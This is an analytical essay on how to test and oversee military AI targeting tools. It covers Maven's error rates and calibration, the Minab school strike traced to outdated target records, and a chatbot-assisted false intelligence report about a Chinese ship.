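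In Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making about ten false detections per square kilometre long after the Americans had started using it there. At that rate, searching a strip 100 kilometres long and 10 wide would yield 10,000 false detections. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first trials in Somalia. Yet during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A program with poor precision can be worth having if someone has time to discard the false detections. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, which is why his agency uses more AI to sift them.

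A high base rate of real targets can also make the software's detections more likely to be correct. In the podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss why American planners might accept weaker recognition in a naval war with China. Commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared stretch of sea, so almost any vessel still there would be hostile, and almost any detection would be correct. This reasoning is sound if the civilians have left, but the software would give no sign if some fishing crews had stayed.

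### Confidence scores and changed conditions

Confidence scores could help staff decide which flags to doubt, provided they are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often the program is right. Of all the objects the program scores at 90%, for example, it should label about 90% correctly. Testers check this by sorting the outputs into bands, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and counting how many in each are correct.

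In December 2021, the US Air Force disclosed a bad calibration failure in an experimental targeting program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well when a sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He was right to find the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, because confidence scores of 25% would have warned the staff.

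Simpson gave only round figures, and other writers have since garbled them. Eltaher cites an *error* rate of about 25% for AI-assisted targeting and multiplies it by 5,000 targets a day to get 1,250 wrong recommendations. The 25% figure seems to come from *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026). The report gives 25% as the share of missile threats that the Air Force program, which was not Maven, detected *correctly*.

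Scores can mislead in a new place even when the images look the same. Suppose testers calibrate a program in an artillery park where half the trailers are launchers. A score of 90% there means that the image has raised the odds that the object is a launcher from even to 9 to 1. In the farming province, only one object in 200 is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 199. The same image raises them to 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%, but the screen will still show 90% unless someone has adjusted the scores for the new place.

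More often, the images change too. Maven's models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Early versions had labelled clouds as flying school buses and rocks as buildings. *Point, click, destroy* reports all these examples but doesn't explain how the success rates were measured. Still, the drop from 70% to 30% is too large for the measurement method alone to explain.

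Developers can repair such failures. At the start of the war in Ukraine, according to Manson, American teams gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. CSET describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, as careful users should. But users can only react to errors they notice. A tractor labelled as a tank is easy to spot on a screen, but a launcher that the program has missed doesn't appear there.

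Retraining also requires suitable images. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Developers therefore often generate artificial images. These may be fine for training, but testers who also rely on artificial images will learn only that the program recognises missiles as the developers imagine them.

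An enemy will deliberately cause more errors. Armies can build plywood launchers, which add false positives, and hide real ones under farm tarpaulins, which adds false negatives. A Ukrainian weapons maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works well in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Iran's fixed military sites may have suited the software for the same reason, and success there would be weak evidence that it would work in a war against mobile launchers in forests.

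A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples, so a score on it holds only for those sensors, that terrain and that mix of objects. Even a well-made benchmark can't include decoys that the other side hasn't built yet. A commander about to use a system somewhere new needs a local test, even a small one. A few hundred recent images, hand-labelled by analysts, would reveal a collapse in accuracy like the one in the Philippines, but they would be too few to establish an error rate of 0.3%.

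### What the published tests found

The best-known test of Maven is almost three years old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The Kyiv Independent says the comparison used various types of imagery, while Toh and Ayoub say Maven scored 60% in near-perfect conditions. Neither account gives the number of images, the time soldiers had to look at them, or the soldiers' accuracy in snow.

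They also give no precision figure, and the 60% appears to be recall. The test does suggest that replacing the soldiers with the software that day would have meant missing many more tanks. It doesn't show how soldiers and software would have done together, which is how the armed forces use Maven.

Journalists still quote these results as if they described the present system. Tech Brew cited them in its coverage of the Iran war and broadened "a tank" to "objects". But developers at the 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, and if they have kept up that pace, Maven has been through about eleven cycles since the article appeared. Image recognition has also improved generally. The current models are probably well above 60% accurate on clear pictures, though outsiders can't know how well they do in snow. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved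 dramatically "by all accounts", but it doesn't cite a test.

An older American system, Raven Sentry, did better in its comparison. It looked for signs of coming insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, using past attacks, commercial satellite data and open sources such as reports of political gatherings. By October 2020 it was 70% accurate, about the same as human analysts but much faster, according to The Decoder. *Raven Sentry*, an account published by the US Army War College, describes the aim as helping analysts process large volumes of information more quickly. If the comparison was fair, this is a real gain, because analysts got equally good warnings in less time. It would still help to know whether attacks followed 70% of the warnings or warnings preceded 70% of the attacks. In the first case, troops could be responding to false alarms 30% of the time. In the second, 30% of attacks came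 without warning and could have hit undefended villages.

There is little newer evidence. In summer 2025, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that target recognition on board the drones had not succeeded. In an Air Force planning exercise, AI tools wrote ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, though Breaking Defense reports that not all of them would have worked. After the air war in Iran, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stressed that his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but he gave no results. Manson thinks the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't, and of when officers decided not to rely on one.

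### When speed improves accuracy

Whitworth's agency does publish error figures for some of its more routine software. In the same speech, he reported that a tool for handling maritime safety messages had cut processing and preparation time by about 65% and data-entry errors by 35%. Both improvements probably come from people retyping less. CSET makes a similar point about targeting without Maven, when staff worked by hand at every stage from collecting the data to seeking permission to fire. Someone who copies coordinates from one screen to another will eventually swap two digits, and automatic transfer removes both that error and the delay.

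Speed also matters when the target moves. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour is ten kilometres away after ten minutes, so a slow process will give the crew an outdated position.

A fast warning can stop an attack. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a single case, and the testers already knew there was a man in the picture, so it doesn't show how often Maven would have raised a false alarm. But it's a good argument for having such a program watch for civilians during every strike.

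The largest gain could come from the time software saves. By Cukor's rough estimate, an analyst with an hour for one site used to spend about 58 minutes collecting data and 2 minutes thinking. If software makes collection ten times faster, it takes about 6 minutes. She can then study the site for 54 minutes, about 27 times as long as before, which gives her time to find out, for example, who owns a building there. Or she can keep giving each site 2 minutes of thought and get through nearly eight sites in the hour, with each one examined no more closely than before.

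CSIS says that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". The arithmetic shows this is possible, but commanders determine whether it happens. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is now moving so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. An armed force could settle this by recording how many minutes its staff spend checking each nomination before and after they get the software.

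### What to ask for, and who could supply it

A judge who hears that a system is fast or accurate could reasonably ask for the figures below. Providing them would not require the armed forces to reveal a particular target or source.

| Figure | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| When the clock started and stopped, and everyone involved, including contractors | Whether a speed comparison is fair |
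| Precision and recall for each type of object, with the base rate and number of cases | How many flags are wrong and how many targets the system misses |
| False detections per square kilometre or hour of video | How much sorting is left for people |
| Share correct in each band of confidence scores | Whether a score of 90% means anything |
| The same results by terrain, weather and sensor, and with decoys | Whether the results will hold in the next war |
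| People alone, software alone and both together, on the same cases | Whether the software helps |
| Minutes of checking per nomination, and the share rejected | Where the saved time went |
| Model version and date of the test | Whether the result describes the system now in use |

It's much harder to say who would produce these figures. The natural choice is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of the Pentagon's major weapons systems and is independent of the programmes it assesses. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved its staff in 2025 and ended all its contractor support. They count 268 systems under its oversight, some of which make extensive use of AI. After those cuts, Feinberg promised that Maven would get rigorous testing as a programme of record.

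Other bodies are closer to the data but less independent. The Pentagon's AI office tests its own algorithms and now also manages the Maven Smart System, so publishing a poor result would embarrass the office itself. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began accrediting image-recognition models in a pilot scheme and had approved two by May 2025, one of which was in use in its own part of Maven. For Scarlet Dragon, the programme hired an outside company, MORSE Corporation, to run continuous tests. MORSE may well have the error rates missing from the public accounts.

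Suppliers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad score. In 2022, a review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff or tools to check whether contractors were following its principles for responsible AI, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

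Congress can turn to auditors, who are good at discovering that a test never took place but would need technical help to run one themselves. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general examined an augmented-reality headset for soldiers and found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals in its wider effort to connect command systems. There is also less evidence from real strikes, since Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times.

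A legislator doesn't have to wait for a new test, though. The organisers of Scarlet Dragon should know which practice targets were real and which the 20 people chose. If they kept the records, someone could work out the cell's error rate now.

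## Checking that target records are current: the Minab school strike

A program with perfect precision and recall can still lead a missile to the wrong building if it relies on an outdated target record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and American records still listed it as part of the base.

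Photographs, videos and satellite images show what the missiles hit. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The officials largely agree on how the target record came to be wrong, but AI's part in the strike is still disputed.

### The strike and the death toll

Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the base, but by 2016 a partition separated the two, according to PolitiFact. Newser lists later signs of a school: a separate entrance, a brightly painted wall, playground markings from as early as 2017, entries in Iranian business listings and dozens of online photographs of the pupils.

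The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They were Tomahawks, which only the United States fired in that war, as Shalev (2026) notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Bloomberg's investigation, as reported by Калинин (2026) in *Удар США по школе в Иране*, counted two missiles, which hit the school and the ground next to it.

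Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 180. In March the Iranian authorities put the toll at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). American outlets reported figures from at least 165, in Michigan Public (2026), to about 180, in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The lowest totals are the most detailed and probably the most reliable. Minab's prosecutor listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and a UN mission counted 157, of whom 123 were children.

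Early lists of the dead contained obvious mistakes. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency said at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. The breakdown also casts doubt on the many reports that the school was for girls only.

### Washington's position and the UN finding

President Trump at first blamed Iran. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the armed forces had evidence almost immediately that they had hit the site of the school. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault by 11 March, but officials have never formally accepted responsibility. In May Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN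 mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

A general from outside Central Command led the full inquiry. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". An official later told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further study. That may be true, but the delay leaves the command that carried out the strike in control of a report on its own conduct. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

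The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

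The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It named the offence as launching an indiscriminate attack and found that the forces had acted recklessly, not that they had intended to kill children. It described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in *UN Report*, Anzalone 2026).

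The mission interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and 75 documents from Iran for its report, which also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity. It had no access to Iran, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), and the US government did not answer its three letters. Its evidence is therefore much stronger on what the building was than on why American staff got it wrong. To explain the error, the mission cites civil-society organisations, which thought outdated intelligence was the most likely cause. Their view is credible, but it doesn't independently confirm what the anonymous officials say about the databases.

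### How the old entry survived

The entry was probably correct at first. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentator's essay, assumes that analysts gave the whole compound a single number in MIDB, the American database of potential targets, and marked an aim point on the future school while the building was still in military use. Planners would then have copied both into a contingency plan for war with Iran. This is a guess based on normal procedure, but it fits what officials have since told reporters.

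In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports this, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. Accounts differ on whether the analyst identified the building as a school or only recorded the new walls and entrances, though either should have prompted a second look. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed its database entry.

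MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab strike was therefore one case of a weakness that the Government Accountability Office had reported in 2020.

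The choice of targets made this weakness more dangerous. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Commanders now needed records that analysts had had little reason to update. The same problem is likely whenever a war moves to a region or a type of target that used to matter less.

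Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that, according to the preliminary inquiry, the coordinates for the strike came from the agency's outdated data. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was years old, and that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources believe this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the intelligence was known to be old, and officers could have caught the error by acting on the warnings.

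American procedure also offers an optional check called target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a nomination. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the Minab target. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

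### Why a confidence score would not show the error

Suppose a planner uses a language model to look up what stands at the school's coordinates. The model retrieves the database entry and reports that the site is a naval facility. A test that compares the model's answers with the database would mark this one correct because it matches the entry. Any confidence score would also be high, because it reflects how well the answer fits the entry, and the model has no information about later changes to the building.

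Suppose that a model reports records correctly 99% of the time and that 2% of military sites change their use each year (both figures are invented). A record that was right seven years ago then has an 87% chance of still being right (0.98⁷). The model's answers about such records would match the real world only about 86% of the time, even though it would still score 99% for reporting them correctly. A perfect model would raise the 86% by one percentage point, while checking the records would raise it by 13.

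The record for the shed with the irrigation pipe is two years old, so at the same rate it has a 96% chance of being right. On a list of 1,000 such sites, about 40 records would be wrong.

Image recognition might not have helped either. A program trained to find tanks and launchers would not normally flag a playground, and a school can look much like a barracks from above. The age of the imagery was also only part of the problem. According to the New York Times, the imagery that American staff used was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. By then the partition had been there for around three years and the playground markings for two. If those dates are right, staff may already have had the evidence in the old picture and could have found it by comparing that picture with an even older one.

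Combining data can also make a single outdated entry look well supported. The plan, the map and the planner's screen may all describe a naval facility because all three took the description from the same database entry, which nobody has checked for years. Without a record of where each description came from, the planner can mistake that one entry for three sources that agree.

### Was AI to blame?

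Some reports say AI was directly involved in choosing the target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that Maven carried over the wrong classification from the database.

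Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on human error of a kind common in war (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Oman Observer). Former military leaders made the same case in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the armed forces use AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed compound would come from a list that Central Command has built over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

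The building was military in 2013 and separate by 2016. Project Maven began only in 2017, with drone video, so AI can't have created the original entry. The people who failed to correct the entry after 2019 don't seem to have been relying on AI to do it either.

But Semafor's sources were describing how target selection normally works, and the New York Times' officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike. Bloomberg's sources for its September investigation had first-hand knowledge of the internal inquiry, so their account deserves more weight, even though they too are anonymous. Their account is compatible with human error. "Recommended" could mean that Maven pulled the site from the existing list, moved it up the list, or only matched a weapon to it. In each case, the software would have passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier.

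Maven may also have made that mistake more deadly by speeding up the campaign. CSIS estimates that without it, commanders could have handled about 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000. They might then have left Minab for later in the week. The school was full that morning because the war had just begun, and according to Amnesty International, its teachers died trying to get the children out. Two days later, the classrooms would probably have been empty. But the navy was a top priority, so the compound might have been among even the first 100 targets.

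The software may also have done harm by giving false reassurance. According to Калинин, people who took part in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to spot outdated or conflicting intelligence by itself. That assumption was understandable because Maven combines so many sources. But the 2019 note was in a tool outside the target database, so Maven never received it and couldn't compare it with the target's entry.

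Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. This is a fair answer about the origin of the error, but it is less convincing to staff who believed they had bought protection against such flaws.

The evidence best fits an old record-keeping failure that the software passed on and probably sped up. EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but this does little to change that account, since that person would have been looking at the same entry. Maven's logs could resolve most of the remaining questions, since they should show when the site entered the strike list, who or what put it there, how it ranked, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

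### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of them. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity near a target, and there are stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

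At Minab, open-source material would probably have been enough to identify the school. It had business listings and photographs online, which a simple search near the coordinates could have found. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and having a person investigate any mismatch. A fresh comparison of satellite images would also have had a good chance of identifying the school, given the wall and the playground.

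The other failures are harder to fix with software. Re-review would have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected the analyst's tool, and the published descriptions of the changes do not mention that. Another alert might not have helped either if, as CNN's sources say, officers had already ignored several. According to Bloomberg, none of the few remaining civilian-protection staff had looked at the site, so a flag might not have reached anyone whose main job was to act on it.

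Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. Suppose Maven flags a building, an analyst confirms that it is a clinic, and Central Command removes it from the target list. Unless someone changes the database entry, another headquarters may select the same building a year later. The error would remain in one system after being corrected in another, much as it did after 2019.

Re-review will also produce false alarms, but the extra work looks manageable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Staff would receive 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, and one civilian target would be missed. At half an hour each, the 108 warnings would take 54 hours to check, or about one day's work for seven analysts. That is little work if it spares nine buildings like the school, and fixed targets allow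 time to do it in advance.

A civilian site that the check missed would most likely be one with little trace online. The farm co-operative in the invented example has no website, and its shed looks the same as it did when the army owned it. An enemy could also exploit the check by adding a fake clinic to a public map. Staff should therefore look more closely whether or not the search finds a civilian listing, because neither result proves what the building is used for.

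The Pentagon has published no test of the changes, though one would be fairly simple to run. Testers could give the new version the target list as it stood on 27 February, before the later corrections, and count what it flags. Since the developers all know about Minab, finding that one school would prove little. The test should include other sites that have changed use, chosen by someone outside the programme, and genuine military sites to measure false alarms.

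### What a judge can check

A review date can make a target record seem more current than it is. People had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a field marked "last reviewed" might have looked quite recent. The important facts are when someone last confirmed what the building was used for, and on what evidence. Without seeing any targets, an oversight official could ask for the share of an approved target list whose use was last confirmed more than a year ago. If nobody records that date, that is itself a serious finding.

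To find out whether databases are linked, the official could ask for a list of every tool analysts use to write notes about sites, and ask which ones send data to the target database. A supplier's diagram is weak evidence because it may show connections that engineers have only planned. A better check would be to enter a harmless test note in each tool and see whether it appears on a targeting officer's screen. Such a test in 2019 could have exposed the gap in an afternoon.

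Links will reveal conflicting notes that somebody then has to resolve. It is useful to ask whether an unresolved conflict blocks approval, who may override it, whether that person has to sign and give a reason, and how many overrides there are in a month. If officers override nearly every warning, either the warnings are poor or the officers have stopped reading them, and a sample of 50 cases should show which.

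Recent imagery is the easiest of these to request and perhaps the easiest to misread. The person checking a record should ask for both the date of the newest picture and the date on which someone compared it with an older one, since a new image that nobody has studied adds nothing. The day and hour of the picture also matter, because a photograph from a weekend or a school holiday would show an empty yard, whereas one from an ordinary school morning might show a hundred children.

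## Checking intelligence written with a language model: the Chinese ship report

Software at Minab passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier, but in another case from the same war, a language model helped to produce a new one. An American intelligence report prepared with a chatbot stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces had aircraft in the air and a boarding party preparing before officials discovered that the claim was false.

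The episode took place in the spring of 2026, and CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) made it public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

### What CNN's sources described

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story. In its account, an analyst at a special operations command had intelligence about the ship's cargo list and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the armed forces.

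Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Officials did not look into the report more closely until just before the planned operation, when they found that AI had helped generate it and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which gives no source for that detail.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the boarding party, and one of those two and a third source described the aircraft. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The latter phrase, the most quoted in the story, is that person's judgement of what a boarding might have led to. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command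 Pacific did not reply to CNN's questions.

The basic story is probably right, since several people described the same preparations. It's less clear how close the Americans came to boarding. Forces can launch aircraft and ready a boarding party while a commander is still deciding, and the accounts don't say whether anyone had given final approval.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how serious the error was. Mistaking a specialised industrial pump for a weapons component would be much more understandable than reporting weapons components in a cargo of furniture.

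CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A person familiar with the government's AI systems thought it was probably a commercial model with a new "skin", according to Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026). A supplier's model running on a classified network would fit both descriptions. If the analyst instead typed secret intercepts into a public website, the episode was also a serious leak.

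We still don't know how officials caught the error, as Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, and this is the most important gap. The armed forces may require a second look at the evidence before every boarding, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. Or one officer may have happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, but they gave no number, and nobody can infer from one error caught in time how many others got through.

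### Official and Chinese responses

Neither government had commented on the story by 21 September, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026), a partisan account hostile to American policy. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue on AI that would include a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related incidents. There is no evidence that the ship incident prompted the idea.

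Such a system could help after an accident, but it would have done little here. A government can only tell the other side about an error it knows of, and the Americans believed their report until the last minute.

On 24 September a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American media reports that US forces were using AI widely in operations. Jiang Bin, its spokesman, replied that people should stay in charge of military AI and that weapons should always remain under human control, according to Sina Finance's news feed (2026). He did not mention the ship. His principle would not have prevented the mistake in the ship case, because people were in charge throughout. They asked the question, sent the report and ordered the preparations.

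Two Chinese specialists gave Feng (2026) more practical advice for *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in Chinese state media. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that the two countries could set up ways to manage such risks without sharing algorithms or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources, which is sound provided the sources are really separate.

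### How a guess becomes a fact

An invented case shows how a chatbot and a busy analyst can produce such a report without making up any details. The farm co-operative from the earlier example has ordered more irrigation pipe, and a freighter is bringing it. The air force has three accurate pieces of information. The ship's manifest lists "aluminium tube, 400 bundles". In an intercepted call, the shipping agent mentions having once worked for a company that supplied a military laboratory. A public article explains that aluminium tubes can be parts of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

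An analyst asks a chatbot what the ship might be carrying. The three facts together fit a familiar story about smuggling, and the chatbot answers, "The cargo appears to be centrifuge components." This is an inference that none of the three sources states. It holds only if the tubes are of the right grade, the agent still deals with the laboratory, and this shipment is meant for it. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34%.

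The answer also combines the manifest, the call and the article in one sentence, so a reader can't see that the word "centrifuge" came from an article about tubes in general. Mentioning a secret intercept makes the claim sound stronger, even though the call was about the agent's career, not the cargo.

Next, the analyst asks for the answer in the standard report form. Reports are meant to be short and direct, so the new draft drops the only two words that expressed doubt and reads, "The vessel is carrying centrifuge components." In a summary for commanders, somebody shortens this again to "nuclear weapons components". Each edit looks like a minor change of wording, but a claim with a one-in-three chance of being true now reads like an observation.

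Finally, Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers had sensible reasons to trust that format, because until recently a clean report in the right form meant that a trained person had spent some hours on it. A language model produces an equally clean report in seconds, whatever the quality of the analysis, so readers can no longer take a clean report as a sign of care.

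Under the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, military systems should be traceable, reliable and governable. In the invented case, tracing the word "centrifuge" to its source would have been enough to stop the report.

### Three errors under one name

Most accounts of the ship call the error a "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false output. The word covers several failures, and CNN's description of a chatbot that "inaccurately identified" the cargo could fit any of them. The model may have invented an entry that was not on the manifest. It may have attached a true fact to the wrong ship or document. Or it may have read everything correctly and drawn too strong a conclusion, as with the pipe. The World Socialist Web Site assumes that the analyst's prejudices shaped the answer. That is possible, because "Could this be nuclear-related?" may produce a different answer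 from "What is this?", but the site offers no evidence of what the analyst typed.

The distinction matters to anyone checking a report or testing a model, because the same check doesn't catch them all.

| Error | In the pipe example | What a checker finds | What a tester can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The manifest lists centrifuge rotors" | No such entry | Share of claims with no source |
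| Wrong attribution | The entry exists, but on another ship's manifest | A real source that doesn't support the claim | Share of citations that support their claim |
| Excessive inference | "The tubes are for a centrifuge" | True sources that don't add up to the conclusion | Share of conclusions later proved right |
| Lost doubt | "Appears to be" becomes "is" | A first draft more cautious than the last | Share of caveats that survive redrafting |

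The Maritime Executive says that the newest models make up results less often than older chatbots but can still be wrong, though it gives no rates. Nobody outside the armed forces knows which model the analyst used, so we cannot use published scores to determine how likely this error was. A score from questions about public facts would also be a poor guide to how a model handles a manifest and a few ambiguous intercepts.

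Small error rates add up in a long report. If a model gets 98% of its claims right and its errors are independent, about one in three reports with 20 claims will contain at least one false statement. At 99.5%, about one in ten will. Most of those statements will be harmless, such as a wrong port of registry, but a reader can't tell which reports contain a serious error.

Customs officers and navies have searched the holds of many ships, so armed forces could measure this by giving a model the intelligence available before each search and comparing its answers with what the searchers found. The test should include many innocent cargoes, since most cargoes are innocent. It should also check calibration by counting how often statements marked "likely" or "confirmed" in the model's reports turn out to be true.

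Testing whether a model drops expressions of doubt is even easier and requires no secret information. A tester could write 200 cautious findings, ask the model to put them into report form and count how many come back without the caution. That would take a few days at most, but someone would have to repeat it with each new model.

### One report that looks like several

Once a false report circulates, other staffs use it. A fleet headquarters might put the claim about the pipe ship in its morning summary. An allied liaison officer might pass it to his own capital, which sends back a warning about the same ship. An analyst who searches for the ship then finds three documents from three organisations that agree, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting.

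The effect on a careful reader can be large. An officer might initially put the odds that the ship is carrying nuclear components at 1 to 10, and think a report like this is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise her odds to 4 to 10, a probability of about 29%. Three independent reports should raise them to 64 to 10, or about 86%. If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, her estimate should stay at 29%, but it will rise to 86% unless she can see where they came from.

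A chatbot with access to the files can make this worse. If someone asks about the ship a week later, it may retrieve the summary and the allied warning and describe the claim as "confirmed by multiple sources", even though one of those sources is its own earlier answer in an official format. People have long made the same mistake, but they can sometimes catch it because they remember writing the original.

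Press coverage of the ship episode shows how repetition can make one report look like several. At least eight other outlets retold the story within about two weeks, but all of them took the incident from CNN, so the evidence is still one article and four anonymous sources.

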